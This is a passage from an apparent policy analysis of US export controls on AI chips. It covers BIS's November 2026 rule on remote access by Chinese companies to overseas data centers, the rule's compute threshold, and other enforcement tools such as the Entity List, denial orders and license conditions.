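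This exclusion greatly benefits the large American cloud companies. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, calls it a five-country carve-out for them. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company would have had to apply for validated status and then stay within limits on the computing power it placed in each country. It now has no such limit in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor needs a license for even its first chip.

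There is a reasonable security argument for treating the two differently, because an American parent company has executives, records and assets in the United States, and BIS can investigate and punish it much more easily than a small company in Johor. But the argument applies equally well in the Gulf. The exclusion covers only the five named countries, so an American cloud company still needs a license to send H100s to its own data center in the United Arab Emirates. The difference may exist only because BIS wrote the two requirements three years apart, or the administration may have wanted to keep its bargaining power in the Gulf.

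The exclusion also depends on where a company is based, which can be a poor guide to who controls it. According to BIS's summary, a company qualifies if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Read literally, this would include a California company with a Malaysian parent. A California company with a Chinese parent would not benefit in the same way, because the headquarters rule separately requires a license to supply it.

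### When computing power for Chinese companies requires a license

BIS put the data center control in a new section of the regulations, § 744.24. A company needs a license to send advanced computing items to a data center if it knows that the data center will use them to provide a "significant" volume of computing power to or for a company that is based in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is based there. Under BIS's text, the control depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based, so it applies to data centers in allied countries as well as risky ones. Johnson instead describes it as a restriction on data centers in countries under US arms embargoes.

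The control covers the chips in entry 3A090, computers in 4A090, related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately, which BIS lists in 3A090.c.

A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the limit is usually 94 servers, or 752 chips. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so its limit is the same. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them cross the threshold.

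This threshold is low by the standards of the Diffusion Rule. It is about 1.5 percent of the three-year cap BIS had planned for each Tier 2 country, and less than half of what a single buyer could have received each year under the exception for small orders. At their theoretical peak speed for 16-bit work, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training compute the Diffusion Rule used to define the most advanced models.

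The low number makes more sense given that BIS says it is concerned about computing power for running advanced models as well as training them. It mentions cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation as possible uses. A few hundred chips can run a capable model for many users, and are also enough for experiments and for training smaller models.

The threshold applies to the computing power each data center supplies, so a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and have 7,500 in total while each operator stayed below the limit. BIS partly addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital, so the sites need not be close together. Two linked sites that each provide 400 H100s to Chinese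 companies have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, which is over the threshold.

The rule on linked sites probably works better against training than against other uses. To train one large model across several data centers, a developer has to connect them closely, which makes them more likely to count as linked. Copies of a finished model can run at different sites without any connection between them, because each copy can answer users independently.

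Cloud operators will also have trouble deciding what to count. Many run a shared pool of chips and assign work to whichever are free, so a Chinese customer may have access to 2,000 H100s but use 300 at a time. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to D:5 and Macau customers from the rest, and it lists the threshold and the aggregation method as subjects for public comment. BIS's preamble describes the recipient of the computing power as "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so an operator with three Chinese customers that use 300 H100s each would be wise to add them together.

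BIS also covers "indirect" access. If a Chinese developer rents chips through a Singaporean reseller, the data center cannot limit its checks to the reseller. BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries to check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls their customers, directly or through other companies. As with other controls based on knowledge, deliberately avoiding the question is not a defense.

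The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS says that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The distinction is sensible in principle and exempts a large, ordinary business use. It is harder to apply to a rented data center because recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models, and several of China's largest internet companies develop both. An operator relying on the exclusion would need a way to know that its customer had not switched from recommender systems to language models.

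BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case, but it presumptively refuses sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries. A Chinese company that wants 1,000 H100s in Malaysia therefore has a better chance of renting them than of buying them, and a rental below the threshold needs no end-use license. BIS says the rule aligns its treatment of remote access with its existing controls on shipments, but the two still differ considerably. One possible justification is that a data center operator can cut off a customer's access, whereas a chip that a Chinese company owns is hard to take back.

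### One operator under both tests

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company is building a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and orders 2,000 H100s from a Taiwanese server manufacturer. It plans to rent 1,000 to an AI developer based in Shenzhen and 1,000 to a software company based in California.

The Taiwanese manufacturer needs a license for all 2,000 chips because they are going to Malaysia. The California customer's use of half of them over the internet does not change this. The Malaysian company will receive and operate the chips, so they are most naturally "destined to" a Malaysian company. If the California company bought its own chips and paid the Malaysian company only for space and electricity, it might count as the end user, and the exclusion for American companies could then apply to its half of the order.

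The manufacturer also needs a license under § 744.24 if it knows about the plan. The Shenzhen developer's 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15,832,000, which is over that section's threshold. The chips for the California customer do not count toward the total.

If the Shenzhen developer rented only 700 chips, the total would be 11,082,400 and the end-use control would not apply. The manufacturer would still need a license because of the destination, and reviewers could presumably ask about the Chinese customer when they considered that application. So the 12,000,000 threshold gives a Malaysian operator less freedom than it seems to. It matters more in countries where the destination does not require a license, and for American companies that benefit from the exclusion:

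| Operator and location | H100s provided to Chinese companies | License because of destination? | License under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | 700 | Yes | No |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | None | Yes | No |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 1,000 | No, with reports | Yes |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 700 | No, with reports | No |
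| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 1,000 | No | Yes |

Now suppose the Malaysian operator starts with only American customers. The manufacturer gets its license for Malaysia and delivers the chips. A year later, one customer leaves, and the operator offers 1,000 chips to the Shenzhen developer. The chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, but BIS treats the change as a new transaction that needs a license. The manufacturer did not know about the Chinese customer when it delivered the chips, so the operator must apply for the new license.

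The same duty would apply if the operator had bought the chips secondhand. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers a later change of use even if the holder took no part in the original sale. Owners therefore have to keep checking their customers for as long as they run the chips.

The operator also cannot rely on the *de minimis* exemption, which is why Morrison Foerster calls § 744.24 a "see-through" provision. This may make little difference for a server full of H100s, since the chips account for so much of its value. It matters more for larger systems in which the American chips are a small part of the total value.

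### Why BIS regulates the chip and not the rental

BIS could have written a simpler rule that required a license to rent computing power to Chinese companies, but that would have conflicted with its own legal opinions. In January 2009, it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

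The position followed from the idea that exporting means sending something to someone. A customer in Shenzhen who rents an H100 in Johor sends instructions and gets back results, but never receives the chip. BIS likewise did not regard it as an export when a company let foreign users run a program on its American server without letting them download the program or receive its code or other controlled technology.

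At the start of 2026, BIS still did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief, likewise says that the controls do not clearly cover computing power that a customer rents. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House passed in January 2026, would explicitly give BIS the authority to control such rentals.

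Without the bill, BIS attached the new control to transactions it already had the power to regulate. Sending a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport, and changing its end use there is an in-country transfer. BIS now treats providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies as a distinct end use, so an operator that starts doing this makes an in-country transfer even though the chips stay where they are.

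The first of these steps is fairly secure, since BIS has long based license requirements on what a buyer will do with an item. The second is more open to argument. An operator could argue that its chips' end use had always been cloud computing and that only the customers had changed. BIS could reply that Congress let it define the end uses that threaten national security and that it has done so here. Because Congress exempted export controls from ordinary judicial review, the operator might have few chances to make its argument in court.

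Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. A Malaysian company can still rent 700 H100s to a Chinese developer without needing a license for the rental itself. An operator can also still treat a rental to a customer based in India, for example, as outside the EAR.

Section 744.24 seems not to apply when a data center in the United States rents chips to a Chinese company. Delivering an H100 from a factory in Texas to a data center in Virginia is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, since all three involve a foreign country. BIS also describes the control as one on "overseas" data centers. The US government can watch a data center in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but this is a considerable gap if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips.

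### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

Some data centers were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date (§ 744.24(b)(3)). Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The license must be issued by that date, so an application filed in February would probably be too late.

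Public comments on the rule close on January 19, which leaves BIS four weeks to consider changes to the threshold or the meaning of "linked" before operators must comply. BIS's licensing had already slowed well before the rule created a new source of applications. An operator that cannot get a license in time could reduce its Chinese customers' share to 757 H100s or fewer, though its existing contracts may make this expensive.

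A manufacturer that had not yet shipped an order to a Malaysian-owned company on November 19 generally needed a license from that day. The 90 days do not apply to chip sales in general, although some early coverage suggested they did. BIS provided a separate 30-day period, subject to conditions, for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect.

BIS's legal design is weakest in the provision on existing services. A data center that goes on serving the same customer with the same chips has received no shipment and changed no end use since the rule appeared, so it is not obvious what transaction the license would authorize. This may be why BIS threatens to restrict such operators' future supply rather than simply saying it will fine them. The threat could still be effective, because AI chips age quickly and a cloud company that cannot buy new ones will lose customers.

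The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. These assertions matter to operators because a company that broke the rules in 2025 could owe penalties even if it complies now.

An operator such as a Malaysian-owned company that bought H100s in 2025 and rented them to a Chinese developer has a good argument that it did nothing wrong. BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for Malaysia as a destination at the time, and it had said in its 2009 and 2014 opinions that such rentals were outside the EAR. BIS could hardly blame companies for relying on its published view. The new control also looks like an admission that the earlier rules left a gap, although BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls".

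The argument is weaker if the original purchase was improper. The opinions would not protect an operator that had hidden a Chinese parent company from its supplier, or one that used chips knowing that someone else had broken the rules to obtain them. Congress made such knowing use a separate violation.

Chinese-owned data centers are in a particularly uncertain position. BIS's May 2026 guidance let them keep running chips they might have received without a license, but only until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur that runs 1,000 H100s for its parent presumably provides a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company. On a plain reading of the November rule, the subsidiary must therefore get a license by February or risk losing access to future chips.

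### Chip factories, and what remains of the Diffusion Rule

A Chinese company could also avoid buying American chips by designing its own and having a foreign foundry such as TSMC make them. The foundry may not know what a design is for, especially if the customer is a little-known company in a third country. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this problem with a rule on foundries' due diligence, separate from the Diffusion Rule. Foundries and the companies that package and test chips had to presume that certain advanced logic chips belonged in entry 3A090.a and were meant for data centers. They could overcome the presumption in several ways, and BIS exempted designers it had approved or authorized.

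The November rule removes some of the ways a foundry can show that other designers' chips are harmless. It affects designers based on where they are located or where their ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS says it is reducing the options for designers in places that need a license for AI chips in order to oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries. A chip designer in Singapore may therefore find it harder to get an advanced chip made in Taiwan, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI.

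Much less of the Diffusion Rule survives. BIS removed the worldwide license requirement and the controls on the unpublished weights of advanced AI models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists three new license exceptions that the rule had also created. BIS kept one, License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which covers shipments for making chips and servers. This exception should matter in Malaysia and Singapore, whose companies do a lot of chip packaging and testing. Without the exception, the new license requirement could have disrupted the supply of chips to buyers everywhere.

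BIS also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The license requirement for chips shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia depends on that scope. Morrison Foerster calls it a major development that BIS kept these two pieces while rescinding the rest.

Dropping the control on model weights leaves a possible route around § 744.24. A Malaysian company could train a model on its own H100s and then sell the weights to a company in Shenzhen. BIS could argue that the computing power was "for" the Chinese company if the two had arranged the sale in advance. It would have a harder case if the Malaysian company found its buyer only after training the model.

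### Warnings to governments, and the question of who wrote the rule

In a part of the rule addressed to governments, BIS says that Commerce will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower status in the export control system. Commerce may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

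The threat gives host governments a reason to police their own data centers, which BIS lacks the staff and legal authority to do abroad. The threat is also vague, since a government could tolerate evasion by protecting a smuggler, failing to pass its own export control law, or having too few inspectors. These seem to deserve different responses. Import restrictions stand out on the list because they would hurt a country's exporters generally, including many with no connection to chips. They would presumably also need a legal basis outside the export control rules.

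The threat carries less weight because it is unclear which part of the US government is making it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work on it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

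Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said that Commerce was finishing the rule and that it could help the department push back on criticism. That report and BIS's account could both be true if Commerce was preparing to publish a text that others had drafted or rewritten. BIS did not explain why it described the rule's origins as it did. It may have been giving credit, but agencies seldom volunteer that someone else wrote their regulations, and BIS may also have wanted to distance itself from the rule.

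Who wrote the rule probably does not affect its validity, because Congress gave the power to issue export controls to the President and the Secretary of Commerce, and Commerce issued this one. Authorship matters more for how the rule is carried out. Treasury apparently helped decide which countries and data centers would need licenses, although the 2018 Act does not require the Secretary to consult it and it does not normally review chip license applications. BIS still has to process the license applications, decide what counts as a linked data center and answer companies' questions, and the rule lists two BIS officials as contacts.

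## Tools that need no new rule

BIS can restrict chip sales to an intermediary country without writing a rule like the 132-page one of November 2026. It can send a letter to the seller, for example, or put the buyer on a blacklist. Most of these tools apply to one company at a time. They are usually faster than a new license requirement for a whole country, and several leave almost no public record.

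### Letters to individual sellers

BIS can require one company to apply for licenses that its competitors do not need by sending it an "is informed" letter. The 2018 Act gives the Secretary of Commerce this power, and the EAR delegate it to a senior licensing official at BIS. The official can give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days, so a license requirement can start with a phone call. The regulations do not require the official to get the agreement of State, Defense or Energy first.

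BIS used such letters in 2023 to restrict sales to the Middle East. Nvidia revealed its letter in a regulatory filing on August 28. It wrote that the government had told it during its second fiscal quarter about an additional license requirement for some sales of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100 (Al-Monitor, 2023). That quarter ran from May 1 to July 30, so the public learned of the requirement one to four months after Nvidia did. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, received a similar letter, which became public only because an anonymous source told Reuters (report carried by The Jakarta Post, 2023).

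A Commerce spokesperson then said that the Biden administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East". The department declined to comment on whether it had imposed new requirements, according to Nellis in *U.S. denies blocking chip sales to Middle East*. The denial was probably accurate, since a license requirement does not by itself block a sale. But a buyer in Abu Dhabi could still find out whether an order needed a license only by asking the supplier.

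Nvidia disclosed the letter even though it said the requirement did not affect a meaningful part of its revenue. A privately owned server maker that received the same letter would not have had to file anything. Outsiders therefore learn about these letters mostly from large publicly traded companies, and there may be many more letters than are publicly known.

A letter binds only the company that receives it, which is its main weakness. A distributor in Singapore with its own stock of H100s could have kept shipping to the Gulf until BIS wrote to it too. In October 2023, BIS extended the license requirement for the Gulf states to all sellers. It had done much the same in 2022, when it wrote to chipmakers about China a few weeks before its first broad rule. In both years, the letters stopped the largest sellers while BIS finished a rule covering all sellers.

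BIS can send a letter and later undo its effect without amending the regulations, as it did with Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China. By August, BIS was granting the licenses.

### The Entity List

The Entity List is a table in the EAR of foreign companies, institutions and people that sellers need a license to supply. BIS adds names by publishing a final rule, which formally changes the regulations but usually does little more than insert the names. In its listing notices, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gives the legal standard as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company is involved in, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

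Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decide together in the End-User Review Committee, which Treasury joins where appropriate. Adding a company takes a majority vote and removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. A company gets no hearing before it is listed, though it can ask the committee to remove it afterward. BIS estimates that preparing such a request takes 15 hours.

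A listing can take effect at once. In October 2023, BIS announced its chip rules and the listing of 13 Chinese entities in the same week. The listings took effect on October 17 and the chip rules a month later, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Most companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts on the Entity List over advanced chips are in China, but some are in intermediary countries. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published that January, named 16 entities, two of them in Singapore. On November 23, 2026, four days after the new license requirements began, BIS filed a rule listing Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the center of the Nvidia scandal, and six other companies. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that three of the seven are in Malaysia, three in Singapore and one in Thailand. BIS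 cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any of them had diverted a chip.

By then, sellers already needed a license to send AI chips to any of these companies under the new country requirement. The listing goes further because it covers every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary computers and software, and because BIS will review license applications with a presumption of denial. But the listing only restricts what the companies can acquire, so they keep the chips they already have.

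The Megaspeed case also shows that the government can take a long time to use a fast tool. The Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce gave a timeline in a joint statement, summarized by Bot Mutiny. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The government listed Megaspeed 17 months later. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that gives a less flattering explanation for the delay than a long inquiry. The two departments said they issued their statement partly to correct inaccurate information. Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed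 linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

One of the other listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted controlled chips and says it will pursue all legal avenues, but it has few. In 2022, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company. Because Congress had closed off ordinary court review, the company would have had to show that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers, and the court thought it was unlikely to do so.

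### The suspended rule on affiliates

A listing applies to the named company but generally not to its subsidiaries, which is probably why BIS listed several Megaspeed companies separately. This limit also lets the owners of a listed company set up a new one the next day and start ordering again, at least until a seller notices the connection.

BIS tried to fix this on September 29, 2025, with its Affiliates Rule, which took effect the day BIS filed it. The rule extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which it owns at least 50 percent. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the ownership can be direct or indirect, and that BIS adds together the stakes of several listed companies. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a new Malaysian firm and another owned 25 percent, the rule would cover the firm because their combined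 stake would be 55 percent. BIS took the 50 percent standard from the Treasury Department's financial sanctions, and many companies already had systems to check for it.

The Affiliates Rule adds relatively little to controls on AI chip exports to Chinese companies, because the headquarters rule already requires a license to supply their subsidiaries anywhere, whether or not BIS has listed the parent. The Affiliates Rule adds more when the listed parent is based somewhere like Singapore, as Megaspeed is, and also when the goods are not AI chips.

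The rule had been in force for only six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on November 10, 2025, for one year as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027, without taking comments or giving a reason. China announced a two-month extension of its own on the same day. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), Beijing will keep its export controls on 16 American entities suspended to carry out the results of the latest trade talks. The matching dates suggest that the two governments are trading one suspension for the other. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return in January 2027 and automatically restrict every company that Megaspeed owns by half or more.

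### Temporary denial orders

BIS can act even faster against a company it thinks is about to break the rules. The 2018 Act authorizes temporary denial orders, which the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement can issue without hearing the other side if BIS shows that the order is needed to prevent an "imminent violation". An order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. BIS publishes the order and its reasons. The company can appeal to an administrative law judge, who makes a recommendation to the head of BIS.

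An order also restricts more than a listing does. It forbids the company to take part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR, and forbids everyone else to supply the company or service its American equipment. The standard wording also forbids anyone to buy from the company any controlled item that has been exported from the United States. An order is therefore well suited for use against a reseller, since a listing restricts what a reseller can buy but not directly what it can sell. Read literally, though, the ban on buying would not cover a server that went straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia.

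In May 2023, BIS issued a denial order against a network that it said was sending aircraft parts to Russia. It named a Florida company, a Russian airline and Intermodal Maldives, a freight forwarder in the Maldives through which parts had passed. Smuggled chips could follow a similar route. The "imminent violation" standard may be harder to meet for a data center operator than for a freight forwarder, because an operator that rents out chips it already owns may have no new shipment on the way. In the November 2026 rule, BIS did threaten to impose "temporary export prohibitions" on foreign companies that help with evasion, by which it probably meant denial orders like the one from 2023.

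### License terms and delay

Once a sale needs a license, the government can attach almost any condition to that license. The 2018 Act lets the Secretary set conditions, and each department that reviews an application can propose them. Conditions might require the buyer to keep the chips at one address, admit inspectors or report who uses the computing power. The government has used such conditions most in the Gulf, where it has tied licenses for chips in the United Arab Emirates to security requirements.

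License conditions are especially useful because they can cover activities that BIS may not be able to regulate directly. For example, BIS could license a shipment to a Malaysian data center on the condition that no Chinese company uses the chips, even below the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The new country requirement therefore lets BIS set separate, stricter terms for each data center, and normally only the parties to the license would see them.

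The government can also hold up exports by delaying its decision on a license application, since the seller can't ship while the application is pending and has no decision to contest. A 1995 executive order requires agencies to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but this period can be paused for several reasons, including checks on the buyer and talks with the buyer's government. Refusing an application takes more work, because BIS must first send the applicant its reasons and allow 20 days for a reply.

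In 2024, officials reportedly slowed licenses for large AI chip sales to the Gulf while they worked out a policy. The delay turned the fairly lenient 2023 license requirement into a temporary stop without changing the published standard. An outsider would have had trouble telling whether the delay was deliberate or caused by a staff shortage, and it could easily have been both.

### Validated end users

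Validated end-user status lets an approved company receive shipments without a license for each one. In return, the company accepts reporting duties and on-site reviews by US officials. The government can offer the status as an incentive and later withdraw it. The committee that runs the Entity List also makes these decisions. It must be unanimous to approve a company but needs only a majority to remove one, the reverse of its rules for the Entity List. A single department can therefore block a company's approval as a validated end user or its removal from the Entity List.

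The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the names of companies approved under its Validated End User program. Most of its experience with the program comes from factories in China, some of which belong to companies from allied countries. BIS created a version for data centers in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), and the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule presumably restored that version.

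Approved companies have reason to worry about how long their validated status will last. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports that BIS removed three companies from the program in December 2024. In September 2025, BIS revoked the status of Chinese factories owned by the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, with 120 days' notice. Both companies had built expensive plants that depend on American equipment. An investor in a Malaysian data center could reasonably conclude that validated status is useful but too insecure to justify borrowing billions.

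### Guidance that changes what a seller knows

BIS can also make existing rules stricter by publishing guidance on them. Many of the controls depend on whether a seller had "knowledge", which includes being aware that something is highly probable. A seller that ignores a warning sign BIS has published will find it much harder to claim that it suspected nothing. BIS can publish guidance without a vote or comment period, and the effect begins as soon as companies can read it.

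On May 13, 2025, as it shelved the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued two guidance documents and a policy statement. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) lists the new warning signs, which include:

- a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022
- a company with little or no presence online
- an unknown delivery or installation address
- a customer or parent company whose headquarters the seller cannot locate
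- a data center that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure to run the chips.

BIS advised sellers to check a customer's ownership and date of incorporation, get written statements about the end user, and take extra care with data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts could power about 980 servers, or 7,800 chips, before allowing for cooling. That is roughly ten times the number that can trigger the data center control of November 2026.

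The warning sign about October 2022 will often flag honest operators in Malaysia, because much of the data center industry there is newer than that. A careful seller would then have to ask more questions, which is presumably what BIS wanted, but a nervous one might prefer an older or American customer.

In the policy statement, BIS said that sellers may need a license if they know that a foreign cloud provider will use the chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. But the underlying controls apply only when the seller knows that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also explains. BIS did not say how much a seller must know about a Chinese customer's military ties to count as knowing that the model is meant for one of those uses.

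This ambiguity weakens the defense a Malaysian operator could draw from BIS's older opinions on cloud services. After May 2025, the operator could not safely assume that every rental to a Chinese developer was lawful, especially if the developer had known military customers. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models, even if the companies had not violated the EAR.

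In the third document, BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in violation of US controls, and that anyone who used them without authorization, in any country, could face enforcement. This made the main alternative to Nvidia legally risky for a data center in Malaysia. BIS first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated US rules, then softened the wording within days by editing the press release.

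### Tariffs and import restrictions

The executive can also put pressure on an intermediary country through tariffs on its exports to the United States. In an October 2025 trade agreement, the United States set a 19 percent tariff on most Malaysian goods and exempted some others, while Malaysia committed to align with US export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. The United States used access to its market to get a commitment that BIS could not have obtained by regulation.

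The legal basis for that pressure weakened in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law President Trump had used to impose the tariffs does not authorize tariffs. The Bureau of Industry and Security still included import restrictions in its November 2026 warning to countries that tolerate evasion. The government would now probably have to rely on laws such as Section 232, which covers imports that threaten national security, or Section 301, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. Both require an investigation first, by Commerce under Section 232 and by the US Trade Representative under Section 301.

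For this reason, import restrictions are among the slowest of these tools, though the targeted government may concede before an investigation ends. The threat is also most credible against a country that sells a lot to the United States, and how much a country sells there has little to do with how many chips pass through it.

### What outsiders can see

| Tool | Speed | Reach | Publicity | Ease of reversal |
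|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Immediate | The company that receives it | Secret unless the company discloses it | Easy, by another letter |
| Entity List | Immediate once the committee votes | Everyone who supplies the listed company | Public | Hard, needs a unanimous vote |
| Temporary denial order | Immediate | All dealings with the company in items subject to the EAR | Public | Expires within 180 days unless renewed |
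| License conditions | Weeks or months | The parties to one license | Confidential | Fairly easy, by amending the license |
| Delay | Immediate | One applicant, or all those from a country | Largely invisible | Easy, by deciding the application |
| Validated end-user status | Months to grant | One company at approved sites | Public, though not every detail | Easy to revoke, hard to restore |
| Guidance | Immediate | Every seller | Public | Easy to withdraw |
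| Import restrictions | Usually months | A country's exporters | Public | Fairly easy, often through a trade deal |

Secrecy has some good uses. US officials can send Nvidia a private letter without alerting a suspected smuggler. Confidential license terms protect a buyer's business plans and let a partner government accept conditions it might have to reject if its voters could read them.

But the government can also use letters and license terms to treat similar buyers differently without explaining why. Two Malaysian companies might apply for the same number of H100s in the same week, and one might get them in a month with light conditions while the other waits a year. Neither would know how the other was treated. The second company could expect little help from the courts. Congressional committees can ask for license records, but they first need to suspect a problem.

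In the Megaspeed case, lawmakers found out late. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), and House Democrats have asked for records. Both acted after press coverage of events more than a year old. The delay may also have left other sellers without warning. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but a no-sell list binds only the company that keeps it. Until the listing in November 2026, a server reseller that checked the Entity List would not have found Megaspeed on it.

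## The case for requiring a license by country

BIS can list a company or write to its supplier only once it has a reason to suspect someone. Supporters of country-wide licensing want BIS to review sales before then by requiring a license for every shipment to a country where the risk of diversion is high.

Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in January 2025 that countries like Singapore should face "strict licensing requirements absent a willingness to crack down on PRC transshipment". They pointed out that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter, although Nvidia said that most of those shipments went to users elsewhere.

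That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows that many companies buy chips through Singapore but not where the chips end up. It would include purchases by an American company that pays through its Singapore office. A license requirement also depends on where the chips are delivered, so a server billed in Singapore and delivered to Texas would not need a license.

Supporters have defended the data center control much more vocally than the country licensing that BIS adopted for five countries in November 2026. Moolenaar praised the November rule for "closing dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years", but his statement, in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), was about remote access and did not mention the five countries. The country requirement rests on several separate arguments.

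### New companies and slow lists

An essay in The Republic of Agora (2024) compares hunting chip smugglers to playing whack-a-mole, because smuggling networks "vanish, and reemerge elsewhere as quickly as they can be identified". The essay recommends allowing only screened chip sellers and logistics companies to operate, which it says "limits the number of tunnels made available to the moles". This differs from licensing by country, but both require companies to get permission before they trade.

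Suppose a smuggler needs three months to register a company, order servers and ship them on, and BIS needs 18 months to find and list that company. The smuggler can use six companies in a row before the first listing takes effect, or all six at once. If BIS works twice as fast, the smuggler can still use three in a row. Under a country-wide license requirement, each new company needs a license before its first delivery.

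The headquarters rule and the suspended Affiliates Rule don't solve this problem, because both depend on who owns the buyer. A smuggler can hide the real owner by registering the company in a local resident's name.

BIS listed Megaspeed about two years after opening an investigation, but the delay may have had little to do with how fast BIS can work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce was late to act. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce stalled the listing for months despite pressure from Bessent and others.

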